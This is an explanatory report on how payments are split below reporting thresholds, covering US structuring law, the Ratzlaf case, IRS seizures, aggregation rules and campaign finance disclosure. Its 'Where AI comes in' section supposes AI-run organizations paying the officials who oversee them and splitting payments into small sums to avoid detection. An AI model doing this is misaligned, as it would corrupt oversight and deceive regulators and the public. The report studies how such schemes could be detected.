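# Splitting political payments below reporting thresholds: could AI-run organizations do it, and what would reveal them?

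## What is a reporting threshold, and why would anyone split payments to stay under it?

A reporting threshold is the amount above which a law requires a payment to be reported or the payer to be publicly named. In the United States, a bank files a report with the Treasury when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. An American political committee, a body that raises and spends money on elections, must give the Federal Election Commission (FEC) the name of each person who gives it more than $200 over a set period, and the FEC publishes the list. Smaller payments are still recorded in somebody's accounts, but usually no report names the payer. Someone who wants to move a large sum without such a report can therefore try splitting it into smaller payments. Congress outlawed this tactic, known as structuring, in banking in 1986, and political donors have the same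 reason to try it wherever the law requires only larger givers to be named.

### Why the law leaves small payments alone

Some laws require a report on every payment. La Raja (2013), in *Political Participation and Civic Courage*, counted seven American states that required campaign donors' details from the first dollar. Most legislatures exempt small payments, partly because of the paperwork. International guidelines on party regulation, which the Carter Center collects in a database of election standards, call for disclosure of donations above a minimum amount and for reporting formats that are "not overly burdensome". There is a similar dispute in banking, on a larger scale. Banks send their reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, under a $10,000 threshold that dates from 1970. In July 2026 members of Congress from both parties pressed FinCEN's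 head to raise it, as Roland (2026) reported in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties to raise AML*. By September the Treasury was considering higher thresholds, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

The paperwork argument is weaker for campaigns. They must already track every donor to know when repeat gifts add up to the threshold or the legal maximum. *A Better Balance for Campaign Finance Disclosure* (Vandewalker, 2026) concludes that sending the FEC the complete list would add little work, and the FEC notes that some committees already choose to name every donor.

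Privacy is the better reason, because some donors to a 2008 California ballot measure against same-sex marriage reported death threats after the state published information about them, and anyone can now search such records online in seconds. Vandewalker, writing for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, would therefore raise the threshold for public disclosure to $800 or more, roughly what the 1980 threshold of $200 is worth today. Jouan-Stonestreet (2025), in *Guidelines on Political Finance*, a handbook for the Council of Europe, also wants lawmakers to balance transparency against the protection of personal data.

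A threshold also makes it easier for voters and investigators to see who might be buying influence, which is the main purpose of disclosure. A $50 gift buys very little influence. By Vandewalker's figures, more than 14 million people were small donors in the 2020 American election, and fewer than 6 million gave larger amounts. Small donations made up 30 percent of the money that candidates raised. A list of only the larger donors is much shorter than a full list, and it covers the people whose money is most likely to matter to a politician.

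### Why payments gather just under the line

A $201 gift helps a campaign about as much as a $200 gift, but only the $201 gift puts the giver's name on a government website. Any rule with a sharp cutoff creates a small incentive to stop just short of it.

Public purchasing in Colombia gives unusually clear evidence of this. Officials there may use a quick, less formal procedure for purchases with an estimated value at or below a legal limit, which changes every January with the minimum wage. In *Discretion at the Margin*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) found 49,631 more purchases just below that limit than a smooth distribution of values would predict. The excess disappeared when they tested the previous year's limit, which rules out the explanation that officials simply like round numbers. Staying below the limit gave officials speed and discretion, not secrecy, so a threshold can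 influence people even when they have nothing to hide from the public.

Private donors respond to thresholds too, often for innocent reasons. In a 2011 survey experiment, La Raja asked 1,000 American adults how much they would consider giving to a candidate who shared their views. One randomly chosen group also read that the names of people giving over $50 would be posted on the internet. Fewer people in that group offered $100, and more offered $50 or $25. Their average offer was $48, compared with $101 among people who read no warning. The drop was largest among past donors who said their views were very different from those of their family, co-workers and neighbours, which fits a wish for privacy better than a wish to corrupt. These gifts were hypothetical, and when La Raja compared real giving in states with low and high thresholds, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically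 significant.

La Raja's respondents stayed under the threshold by giving less. Someone who splits a payment wants the whole sum to arrive, which takes more effort. Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2025), in *Searching for Smurfs*, a study of money laundering, describe a trade-off between the effort of arranging payments and the risk of detection. Suppose a person divides a sum S into payments of size x, and each payment takes an amount of effort c to arrange. There will be S/x payments, so the total effort is c × S/x, which falls as the payments get larger. The risk of detection, however, jumps once x crosses the threshold. A calculating splitter who knows the threshold will therefore choose payments just below it, since smaller ones add work and reduce the risk only slightly. Economists call the resulting cluster of payments bunching. Researchers disagree about whether real launderers calculate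 this carefully.

### The vocabulary of splitting

*Structuring* is dividing a sum into smaller payments to avoid a report. A shopkeeper with $19,800 in cash is structuring if he deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday so that the bank won't file one. If he just happened to take in $9,900 twice that week, the same deposits would not be structuring, although the bank's records would look identical. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005) includes the purpose in its definition, and FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of the American bank examiners' manual, warns banks not to assume structuring from two such deposits without looking into the customer's history. Much of the difficulty in this subject comes from having to infer the payer's purpose from records that don't show it.

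*Smurfing* is structuring through many people or accounts, as when the shopkeeper gives cash to several cousins and each deposits part of it. The cousins may not know what they are part of. Jensen and colleagues, like many bankers, use "smurfing" and "structuring" interchangeably. The narrower sense is more useful for comparing banks with campaigns, because recruiting cousins is a different problem from making several trips to the bank.

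An *aggregation rule* adds separate payments together before comparing the total with a threshold. The *Aggregation* provision in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, treats two $6,000 cash deposits made on the same day at different branches of a bank as one $12,000 deposit if the bank knows that both were made by or for the same person.

*Itemization* means listing a donor by name in a campaign finance report. A person who gives a committee $250 is listed individually, while a person who gives $150 may appear only as part of a lump sum. According to the FEC's *Individual contributions*, the entry includes the donor's mailing address, employer and occupation, the date and amount of the gift, and the donor's total so far. Donors below the threshold may still be named, because most American contributions now pass through online processing organizations such as ActBlue and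 WinRed, which must name every donor, even for gifts of a few cents, as Vandewalker explains.

A *straw donor* gives someone else's money under its own name. In the usual case, as Inside Political Law (2018) describes it, a person who has already given a candidate the legal maximum passes more money through friends and family. This evades a contribution limit, which caps what a person may give, but the same method also works against a reporting threshold. A company or nonprofit can be a straw donor too. Campaign Legal Center's *What Are Straw Donor Schemes and Why Are They a Problem?* gives the example of a company that contributed over $2.5 million two months after it was created. The Center, a watchdog group, alleges in a complaint that the money was really someone else's. Nobody had split that sum into small payments. Splitting keeps names out of a report, whereas a straw donor puts the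 wrong name in it, and a spender can combine the two.

A *common controller* is the person, organization or AI system that decides what several apparently separate payers do. In one case FinCEN considered, a Mr Smith was the main owner of three businesses and had primary signing authority over all their accounts. When one account had too little money for a withdrawal, money from the others covered it. Mr Smith therefore had the main say over the money of what were, on paper, three separate customers.

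### Two ways of counting, four ways of splitting

How hard it is to split payments depends on which payments the law adds together. Ignoring contribution limits, suppose a spender wants to put $10,000 into politics under a law that requires donors who give more than $200 to be named.

If the law compares each payment with the threshold separately, the spender can make 50 payments of $200. None exceeds the threshold, so no name appears in the reports. A single payer could spend even a million dollars this way by making more payments.

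Now suppose the threshold applies to the total that one payer gives the same recipient. A second $200 payment brings the total to $400, and the recipient has to name the payer. Spreading payments over time no longer helps. Each payer can give only $200 without being named, so anyone who wants to move $10,000 this way has to find 50 payers, and $100,000 would require 500.

| Way of splitting | Example with $10,000 | Law counts each payment alone | Law keeps a running total for each payer and recipient |
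|---|---|---|---|
| Over time, by one payer | 50 payments of $200 to one committee | No name appears | Name appears at the second payment |
| Across recipients | One payer gives $200 to each of 50 committees | No name appears | No name appears |
| Across real people | 50 people each pass on $200 of the spender's money | No name appears | No name appears |
| Across legal entities | 50 companies each pass on $200 of the spender's money | No name appears | No name appears, unless the law treats companies with a common controller as one payer |

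American federal campaign law uses a running total. Under the eCFR's *Uniform reporting of receipts*, a committee adds each new gift to the donor's earlier unlisted ones, names the donor once the sum passes $200, and in most cases lists every later gift separately. The total covers a calendar year or, for a candidate's own committee, an election cycle, so a donor can't avoid being named just by spreading gifts over a few days. The banks' aggregation rule covers only a single business day. Deposits of $9,900 on different days therefore never trigger a required cash report, and banking law relies on the separate offence of structuring to reach them.

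Splitting payments across recipients works because a running total normally covers one payer and one recipient. The Australian Electoral Commission's *What's changing?* describes a rule that adds up what the same donor gives to one recipient in a calendar year, and the commission's *FAQs* gives its start date as 1 January 2027. Much then depends on what counts as one recipient. Australia Institute's *Rushed, secretive and dismissive*, a think tank's attack on the same reform, points out that each major party has nine branches and that a donor could give to every one of them. That complaint is about the new caps on gifts, but the same arithmetic applies to disclosure. In the $10,000 example, a spender willing to support five committees instead of one would need only 10 payers, because each payer could give $200 to each committee.

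That leaves people and legal entities. A person used as a straw donor has their own identity, but can report the arrangement to the police or tell friends about it. A company avoids that risk, but it needs registration and usually a bank account, and both leave records that may lead back to whoever set it up. An aggregation rule can also treat companies with the same owner as one payer, but it can do little about 50 unrelated people unless someone shows where their money came from.

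### Where AI comes in

An AI-run organization is a firm, nonprofit or group of entities where AI systems make the everyday decisions, including decisions about payments. People may still own it and sit on its board. For example, an online retailer would be AI-run if AI agents chose its stock and paid its bills under a general instruction from the owner.

One concern is that an AI-run organization might pay to influence the officials who oversee it and want to keep the payments hidden. Splitting payments is tedious for people because they must arrange each one and keep the records consistent, but an AI system might do that work at little cost. This hypothesis still has to be tested against the law, the known cases and the likely costs.

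Software can schedule 50 payments about as easily as one, so it could easily get around a rule that counts each payment alone. If the rule keeps a running total for each payer, splitting the $10,000 in the example would require 50 payers, each a real person or legal entity, or at least able to pass for one. Software also gives a splitter less reason to keep payments close to the threshold, because each extra payment takes almost no effort to arrange. An AI-run organization could send $40 at a time and avoid the telltale bunching at $200. But under a running total, if each payer gave only $40 in all, the same $10,000 would require 250 payers instead of 50.

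## How does US banking law punish structuring?

American banks must report large cash transactions to the Treasury, as well as smaller transactions that they find suspicious. A customer who splits up cash to keep a bank from filing the large-cash report commits a federal crime. The most disputed feature of the law is that it applies even if the customer earned the money legally and paid tax on all of it.

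### The cash report

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 because criminals were increasingly using banks. Under the act, a bank files a currency transaction report for physical currency above $10,000. Checks, wire transfers and other electronic payments don't trigger the report, according to Wolters Kluwer's compliance manual *General rule and definitions*. The report would therefore not cover most American political contributions, which people now make online.

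The aggregation rule for cash is narrow. Under the eCFR text, a bank totals cash coming in and cash going out separately, and treats a weekend deposit as if it arrived on the next business day. The rule covers only transactions that the bank knows are connected, so whether it applies depends on who knows about them. FinCEN once considered a customer who sent cash to the same recipient through two local agents of one money transfer company on the same day. Neither agent knew about the other's transaction, but the company knew about both, so only the company could add them up.

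Regulators have used a period longer than one day for other businesses. For those that receive large cash payments, such as dealers in expensive goods, an interim FinCEN rule added later payments to the first one for a year. A buyer who paid in monthly instalments would trigger a report once the total passed $10,000, even though depositing the same instalments at a bank would not trigger one.

### When two companies count as one customer

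After FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2001) ruled on Mr Smith's three businesses, banks were still unsure how to treat other customers who own several companies. They asked for broader guidance, which FinCEN provided in *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012).

A bank first looks at who carried out the transactions. If it knows that one man put $5,000 in cash into his own account and later that day put $6,000 into his employer's account, it must file a report because he deposited $11,000 in total, even though the money belonged to two different customers.

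The bank also has to consider whose money it was. FinCEN presumes that separately incorporated companies are independent, even if they have the same owner. A bank can set that presumption aside if the companies share staff and an address, if one company's account repeatedly pays another's bills, or if the business accounts repeatedly pay the owner's personal expenses. In FinCEN's example, companies A and B have the same owner and address and constantly mix their funds. An employee of A deposits $6,000 and an employee of B deposits $5,000 on the same day. The bank should file one report for $11,000 that lists both companies.

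Common ownership alone is not enough for a bank to treat companies as one. Banks judge companies' independence by what they learn in the ordinary course of business, and would normally treat commonly controlled companies separately if they actually keep separate staff, premises and accounts. In November 2026 FinCEN proposed requiring financial institutions to collect information to verify who owns their business customers, according to EconoTimes' *US Treasury proposes expanded customer checks for financial firms* (2026). Better ownership records would help a bank work out which companies to compare, but it would still need some sign that they operate as one.

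### The offence

The duty to file a cash report falls on the bank, so for years a customer who kept every transaction under $10,000 broke no reporting duty of his own. Prosecutors therefore tried other laws. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) describes a 1983 case in which they used the False Statements Act to convict a man who had bought some 21 cashier's checks with about $185,200 in cash, partly under false names. A bank draws a cashier's check on its own funds after the customer has paid for it. But several federal appeals courts did not consider structuring a crime, according to *Structuring*, a U.S. Department of Justice manual for prosecutors. Congress responded in October 1986 with section 5324 of Title 31, aimed mainly at people laundering drug money.

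The current law, *31 USC 5324*, forbids causing a bank not to file a required report, causing it to file a false one, or structuring a transaction, if the purpose is to evade the reporting rules. Attempting to structure a transaction or helping someone else do so is also illegal. The section also covers some records that banks must keep, reports by ordinary businesses that receive cash, and declarations of cash carried across the border.

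FinCEN's regulations define structuring broadly, covering a person acting alone, with others or for others, and transactions of any amount, at any number of institutions, on any number of days. The definition therefore includes smurfing, as well as deposits that never total more than $10,000 at any one bank on any one day, if their purpose was to avoid a report.

Structuring carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The maximum rises to ten years, and the fine doubles, if the person was also breaking another federal law or the structuring was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months. On conviction, the court must also order forfeiture of the property involved, so the person can lose the whole sum in addition to any fine.

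### Suspicious activity reports

If banks reported only transactions above $10,000, investigators would not see most split deposits. Banks must therefore also file a suspicious activity report when they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that a transaction of at least $5,000 is designed to evade a reporting requirement under the Bank Secrecy Act. Several smaller transactions can together meet the $5,000 threshold. The reports also cover other signs of crime and non-cash transactions. For money services businesses, such as money transmitters and check cashers, the threshold can be as low as $2,000.

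A bank generally has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report after it first detects the facts, or up to 60 if it can't identify a suspect. It has to judge whether a pattern of deposits looks deliberate. Someone who keeps every deposit at $9,000 avoids the automatic report, but may cause the bank to file a suspicious activity report, which gives investigators much more information.

### A gambling debt reaches the Supreme Court

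In October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 debt playing blackjack at the High Sierra Casino in Reno, Nevada. He had a week to pay. He came back with $100,000 in cash and said he didn't want anyone to write a report. A casino official told him that the casino had to report cash payments above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check for the full amount without a report. The casino then provided a limousine and an employee to take him to nearby banks.

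The banks had to report large cash transactions too. Ratzlaf went from bank to bank buying cashier's checks for $9,500 each. At some of them he and his wife tried to buy two, one for each of them, and cancelled when they learned the bank would have to file a report. He paid off $76,000 of the debt with these checks. A few weeks later he gave three other people cash to buy more.

Ratzlaf admitted splitting the money to avoid the banks' reports, but said in his defence that he hadn't known this was illegal. The trial judge told the jury that whether he knew didn't matter, and the jury convicted him. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the judgment in January 1994 by five votes to four.

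The case depended on the word "willfully". Section 5324 already required that a person act for the purpose of evading the report, but the criminal penalties were then in a separate section, which applied only to people who "willfully" violated the law. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the majority, reasoned that the word would be pointless if it only repeated the purpose requirement. The government therefore had to prove that Ratzlaf knew structuring was unlawful.

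Prosecutors had argued that nobody splits cash this way innocently. Ginsburg disagreed, and gave the example of a small business owner who thinks cash reports make a tax audit more likely, and so takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week instead of a larger sum once a week. Other people might fear that a report would attract burglars, or want to hide money from a former spouse. Ginsburg also pointed to an 1862 law that put a two-cent tax on checks of $20 or more. The Court had said in 1873 that a person could lawfully avoid the tax by writing two checks for $10.

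Justice Harry Blackmun thought the majority had abandoned the ordinary rule that ignorance of the law is no excuse. Ten federal appeals courts had read the statute his way, and only one differently. He argued that a person convicted of structuring must already know that the government regulates large cash transactions, so the conviction could hardly be an unfair surprise. He also warned that the ruling would make most prosecutions difficult or impossible. Ginsburg replied that juries could infer knowledge from a defendant's conduct, as an appeals court had said in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987).

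Blackmun was more accurate about the immediate effects. Investigators had generally not gathered evidence of what suspects knew about the law, and the U.S. Department of Justice records that prosecutors had to drop many pending cases. People with existing convictions also began asking courts to overturn them. Congress amended section 5324 that September, eight months after the decision, giving it its own penalties and leaving out the word "willfully". Since then, prosecutors have had to prove only that the defendant acted to evade the report.

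### Why splitting lawful money is a crime

Under the 1994 amendment, Ginsburg's business owner commits a crime by splitting her deposits to stop the bank from filing a report, even though she earned the money honestly and may have paid all her taxes. The offence does not depend on where the money came from. Congress was protecting the government's access to information, which split deposits block whether or not the cash was earned legally.

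There is a practical argument for covering legal money too. Investigators use cash reports to decide which money to examine. If the offence covered only illegal money, prosecutors would have to prove the underlying crime first, without the report that might have led them to it. The drawback is that guilt depends on the depositor's reasons, as with the shopkeeper's two deposits of $9,900. One example given at a February 2015 hearing of the House Ways and Means Committee (2016) was a restaurant owner who splits a deposit because a teller mentioned that smaller deposits mean fewer forms, and who is guilty even if he has no idea that this is a crime.

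Courts have sometimes found it hard to distinguish illegal structuring from small deposits made for innocent reasons. In a 1992 forfeiture case that Ginsburg cited, a person had deposited a large cash gift in amounts under $10,000. The gift came from an elderly woman who hid money around her house. An appeals court refused to let the government keep the money without a trial, because a jury might believe that the recipient was protecting the woman's privacy and worried about burglars.

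### The seizures from small businesses

The purpose test did the most harm when the government used civil forfeiture, a case against the property itself, to take money without charging anyone. The government needs probable cause to seize a bank account. To keep the money, it must show that, more likely than not, the owner split the cash, knew about the bank's duty to report, and meant to avoid the report.

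The best figures on these cases come from *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Auditors took a random sample of civil seizures from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which structuring was the main legal basis. They could determine the source of the money in 278 cases. In 252 of them, or 91 percent, they found no evidence that the money came from crime or was involved in any crime other than structuring. The IRS identified tax violations in 21 of those 252 cases. In the other 231, owners lost $17.1 million, an average of about $74,000 per case. Most of these owners were businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as shops, restaurants and gas stations.

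IRS agents relied mainly on patterns of transactions to justify seizures. They usually interviewed the owners afterwards, often on the same day and before the owners knew their money had been seized. The agents used the answers to establish knowledge and intent. In 54 cases the owners gave realistic explanations, and in 43 of those the auditors found no sign that the agents had considered them. Only one of the 252 owners pursued her case to a judge's decision, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline.

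Money may have encouraged the practice. State and local agencies that worked with the IRS could request up to 80 percent of an investigation's proceeds, and other agencies received $25.3 million of the $57.5 million forfeited from seizures in fiscal years 2012 to 2015. Some prosecutors' offices also favoured "quick hit" seizures, which they could settle without long investigations.

These figures show that when agents could act on the deposit pattern alone, they used a law aimed at drug money mostly against lawful businesses. They don't show that 91 percent of all people who structure have legal money, because the sample left out criminal forfeitures and seizures based mainly on other laws, where illegal money is probably more common. TIGTA also thought many of the deposit patterns were compelling and might point to tax avoidance that the IRS never established.

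The IRS's criminal investigation chief, Richard Weber, answered that his staff had never broken the law, because the Bank Secrecy Act makes no distinction between legal and illegal sources of money. In his response, quoted in Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*, he added that the IRS had already changed its policy. In October 2014 it stopped seizing legal money for structuring alone unless there were exceptional circumstances. Investigations with civil structuring seizures fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 in fiscal year 2015. From June 2016 the IRS also sent about 1,861 letters to people who might be able to ask for their money back, and it had received 454 petitions by the time of the audit.

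Congress turned the policy into law in July 2019 through the Taxpayer First Act, as Reason's *New Law Stops IRS From Stealing People's Money* reported. Under the U.S. Code's *Search and forfeiture of monetary instruments*, the IRS may now make a civil seizure for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner split it to conceal another crime. It must try to notify the owners within 30 days. An owner who asks for a hearing in time gets the money back unless a court finds probable cause, normally within another 30 days. These limits apply only to the IRS. Prosecutors can still charge someone for splitting lawful money, and a conviction still leads to forfeiture.

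### The rules in late 2026

Banks also disliked the system, because regulators can penalize a bank that fails to report suspicious deposits, so the safe choice is to report almost anything close to $10,000. In October 2025, FinCEN and four banking regulators tried to change this. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) states that one or more transactions near $10,000 are not, by themselves, enough to require a suspicious activity report. The bank needs some reason to suspect evasion, and it doesn't have to record why it decided not to file. The regulators said these answers changed no legal requirement, and banks may still use automated monitoring. Even so, a bank that follows the answers closely would probably report fewer innocent shopkeepers, and might miss some careful structurers whose deposit sizes are the only visible sign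 of evasion.

FinCEN has instead lowered the reporting threshold for some businesses near the Mexican border. In March 2025 it ordered money services businesses in 30 ZIP codes in California and Texas to report cash transactions above $200. A federal court temporarily blocked the order, and in September FinCEN issued a new one with a $1,000 threshold, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases new southwest border geographic targeting order* (2025). The latest version, FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026), runs from September 3, 2026 to March 1, 2027. It covers cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000 in parts of five Texas counties and three in New Mexico, although court injunctions still exempt some Texas businesses. Businesses must also verify the customer's identity before completing a transaction.

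These orders create a new reporting threshold that people may try to stay under, and FinCEN encourages businesses to report customers who appear to be doing so. Section 5324 expressly covers evasion of such orders, so a customer in El Paso who splits $1,500 into two payments to avoid a report can commit the same offence as someone who splits $15,000 at a bank elsewhere.

For the rest of the country, lawmakers and banks are pushing for higher thresholds. A Senate bill would raise the cash threshold from $10,000 to $30,000 and the main suspicious activity threshold from $5,000 to $10,000, with inflation adjustments every five years, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025). ICBA (2025), a trade group for community banks, asked the Treasury for the same two figures, arguing that the current thresholds catch far more transactions than Congress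 intended. A House committee sent its own bill, U.S. Congress' *H.R. 1799* (2026), to the full House in March 2026. In June the House Financial Services Committee (2026) complained in a letter that FinCEN had left the thresholds out of its proposed rewrite of banks' anti-money-laundering duties. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the department was working on increases that would account for how long a bank had known a customer, PYMNTS reported. That would make sense for a restaurant with twenty years of steady deposits, and would raise the thresholds less for a company formed last month.

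Financial institutions must keep records of electronic transfers of $3,000 or more and pass identifying details along with the payment. In 2020, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed lowering the record-keeping threshold to $250 for transfers into or out of the United States, and FinCEN proposed the same change to the threshold for passing details along. They received nearly 3,000 comments, some warning about costs for small institutions and for people sending money to relatives abroad. The agencies withdrew the proposals on November 9, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026), and the $3,000 thresholds remain.

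### Why the system can reach split payments

The regime works as well as it does partly because someone other than the person hiding the money files the report. Ratzlaf could avoid the reports only by dealing with several tellers and a casino manager, each of whom saw a payment and had a duty to the government. A bank also sees payments over time and knows a lot about the account holder, so it can notice patterns that a single deposit wouldn't reveal.

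The duty to report suspicion makes that knowledge useful below $10,000. Without that duty, anyone who knew the threshold could safely stay under it. The purpose test closes the remaining gap, because deliberate evasion is illegal at any amount. The test also requires evidence of intent, and the seizure cases showed how badly enforcement can go when officials treat a pattern as proof.

It is less clear how many serious criminals the system catches. In 2020, Congress required agencies to publish statistics on how they use banks' reports. Anthony (2026), testifying for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told a House committee in May 2026 that the agencies had still not published them.

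Section 5324 also covers only the reports and records it lists, and campaign finance reports are not among them. A donor who splits contributions solely to stay off the FEC's public list does not commit structuring under banking law.

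## Does political finance law forbid splitting, and whose payments does it add together?

American campaign finance law has no equivalent of section 5324, the banking offence of structuring. A donor who splits his own money into small gifts to stay off the FEC's public list breaks no federal election law, as long as he gives under his own name and keeps within the contribution limits. Congress instead required running totals, which make it pointless to split a gift to a single committee, and banned giving in someone else's name, which makes straw donors illegal. Germany and Austria have made splitting itself an offence. None of these rules deals well with several companies that share a controller and spend their own money.

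### The American thresholds

Federal law treats gifts, advertising and lobbying separately. An independent expenditure is spending on a message that expressly urges people to vote for or against a candidate and isn't coordinated with any candidate or party. An electioneering communication is a broadcast, cable or satellite ad that mentions a federal candidate and airs within 60 days of a general election or 30 days of a primary. The U.S. Code's *Title 52—Voting and Elections* sets most of the amounts below. The lobbying figures took effect in January 2025 and come from *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), by the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House.

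| Trigger | Amount | What counts | Period | Whose payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A committee names a donor | More than $200 | Gifts to that committee | Calendar year, or election cycle for a candidate's committee | One donor's |
| A candidate's committee gives 48-hour notice of a late gift | $1,000 or more | A gift that arrives less than 20 days but more than 48 hours before an election | None: each gift counts alone | One donor's |
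| A spender files a quarterly report | More than $250 | Independent expenditures on one election | Calendar year | One person's, group's or organization's, if it is not a political committee |
| A spender files a 24-hour or 48-hour report | $1,000 in the last 20 days before an election, $10,000 earlier | Independent expenditures on one election | Calendar year | One spender's, including a political committee's |
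| A spender reports electioneering communications | More than $10,000 | The cost of making and airing the ads | Calendar year | One person's or organization's |
| A group registers as a political committee | More than $1,000 | Money raised or spent to influence federal elections | Calendar year | One group's |
| A lobbying firm registers for a client | More than $3,500 | Lobbying income from that client | Quarter | One firm's, for one client |
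| An organization with its own lobbyists registers | More than $16,000 | All its lobbying expenses, including payments to outside firms | Quarter | One organization's |

The 48-hour notice is the only trigger here that doesn't count earlier payments. A donor who gives a candidate several $750 gifts in the last two weeks of a campaign can avoid the notice, but the committee still has to name him in its next regular report because his total is above $200. That report may come out after the vote, so splitting a late gift can delay disclosure but not prevent it.

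Spenders keep a running total of their independent expenditures, but a separate one for each election. According to the FEC's *Reporting independent expenditures on Form 5*, a spender adds the cost of an ad supporting a candidate to the cost of an ad attacking that candidate's opponent. The spender does not add spending on a Senate race to spending on a House race, or spending on a primary to spending on the general election. Someone who spends $250 on each of four contests therefore does not have to file a report. The FEC's reading is more generous to spenders than the text of the statute, which sets the $250 threshold for a calendar year and does not mention separate elections.

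The $1,000 trigger for political committees applies to groups, and the Supreme Court has narrowed it to those that a candidate controls or whose major purpose is electing or defeating candidates. A registered committee has to disclose its finances in full. When it gives money to another committee, the U.S. Code requires the recipient to name it whatever the amount, so the $200 threshold does not apply. A common controller would therefore gain no secrecy by setting up several registered committees and having each give $50.

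### Why small online gifts are easy to see

Small gifts made through ActBlue, which serves Democrats, or WinRed, which serves Republicans, remain visible even below the $200 threshold because both platforms are conduits. They collect the money and pass it on to the candidate the donor chose. Legally, such a gift, called an earmarked contribution, comes from the donor, not the platform.

According to the FEC, a conduit that is a registered political committee must disclose every earmarked gift, whatever its size, both in its regular report and in a report that accompanies the money. ActBlue therefore lists every federal donation it handles, including those under $200. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the candidate's committee must separately identify any conduit that forwards more than $200 in total during an election cycle.

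A person who gives $10 a month through ActBlue therefore appears in the FEC's database every month, while someone who hands the candidate a $175 check may not appear at all. *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024), from one lawsuit against the rule, contrasts that check with a $3 online gift and argues that treating them differently serves no important public purpose. In February 2025 a donor, Tony McDonald, sued in Texas, claiming that the rule is unconstitutional for donations of up to $200 (FEC, 2025). The donors' complaint about fairness is reasonable, but if they won, investigators would lose most of the public data on small gifts.

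The platforms are a serious obstacle to hiding a large sum. Suppose 50 straw donors each give $200 of somebody else's money online. The recipient doesn't have to list any of them, but the platform lists all 50, with names, addresses and dates. Although those entries don't identify the person who supplied the money, they give an investigator 50 people to question and a set of payments to compare.

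### The ban on giving in another's name

Section 30122 of Title 52 forbids making a contribution in another person's name, knowingly letting one's name be used for such a contribution, and knowingly accepting one. The ban has no minimum amount, and it applies whether the real donor wanted to get around a contribution limit or just to stay out of a report. It covers companies as well as people, so a cousin and a shell company that each pass on a spender's $200 are both part of an illegal scheme.

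In *United States v. O'Donnell* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the ban covers a donor who reimburses others for their contributions as well as one who advances them the money.

The criminal penalties are comparable to those for structuring. When the gifts reach $25,000 in a calendar year, the maximum sentence is five years in prison. But prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted "knowingly and willfully". Congress removed "willfully" from the structuring offence after the Ratzlaf case but left it in the campaign finance law. A donor who didn't know that reimbursing his employees was illegal therefore has a defence that a bank customer in the same position lacks, although he may still face a civil penalty.

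Whether the ban applies depends on where the money came from. Persuading 50 friends to give $200 each of their own money is ordinary fundraising. Spouses have separate contribution limits, even if only one of them has any income. The ban covers contributions, whereas a company that buys its own political advertising is usually making an expenditure.

### When a company's gift counts as its owner's

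Corporations may not give to federal candidates or parties, but they may give unlimited amounts to super PACs, political committees that make independent expenditures and do not contribute to candidates. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Contributions by persons other than multicandidate political committees*, a limited liability company (LLC) may or may not be treated as a corporation, depending on its tax status.

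If an LLC has one human owner and has not chosen to be taxed as a corporation, the whole gift counts as the owner's. If the LLC is taxed as a partnership, the gift counts both as the company's and as its members'. Each member's portion of the gift is proportional to their share of the profits unless the members agree on another division, in which case the gift may reduce only the contributing members' profits. No part of the gift may come from a corporate member's profits. An LLC that is taxed as a corporation, or has publicly traded shares, counts as a corporation.

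These rules close off the simplest way of using companies to split a gift. Someone who owns 50 single-owner LLCs and has each give $200 to the same candidate is treated as having personally given $10,000. The committee would have to name him, and he would have exceeded the contribution limit of $3,500 per election for 2025 and 2026. But the LLC must tell the committee whose gift it is, and a committee that receives 50 false statements might see only 50 unrelated small donors.

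When a corporation gives to a super PAC, the committee records the corporation as the donor, not the people who own or run it. If 50 corporations with the same controller each gave $200 to a super PAC, the $200 rule would not require the super PAC to name any of them. The contributions would be illegal if the controller had supplied the money for them. But if each corporation gave money it had earned in its own business, section 30122 would not obviously apply.

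### When two committees count as one

Under the federal affiliation rule, all committees that the same person, group, company or union has "established, financed, maintained or controlled" share one contribution limit. A company and its subsidiaries therefore can't raise the amount they may give a candidate by each setting up a committee.

Some committees are automatically affiliated, such as those of a parent company and its subsidiary. In less obvious cases, the FEC weighs ten factors listed in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Contribution limitations for affiliated committees and political party committees; transfers*. It considers whether one organization owns a controlling stake in another, can direct how it is run, or can appoint and demote its decision-makers. It also looks for overlapping members, overlapping officers or staff, and employees who have moved from one organization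 to the other. Other factors are whether one organization provides significant funds to the other, arranges for someone else to provide them, or played a significant part in creating it. The last factor is whether the two have similar patterns of contributions or contributors that indicate a formal or ongoing relationship.

The list is not exhaustive, and no single factor is decisive. It resembles the signs that FinCEN tells banks to look for, such as shared staff and accounts that pay each other's bills, but it also includes the pattern of payments as evidence. This would matter for an AI-run organization, whose entities might share no officers or employees because software does the work. They might still be affiliated because one person created them all or because they give to the same candidates in the same way.

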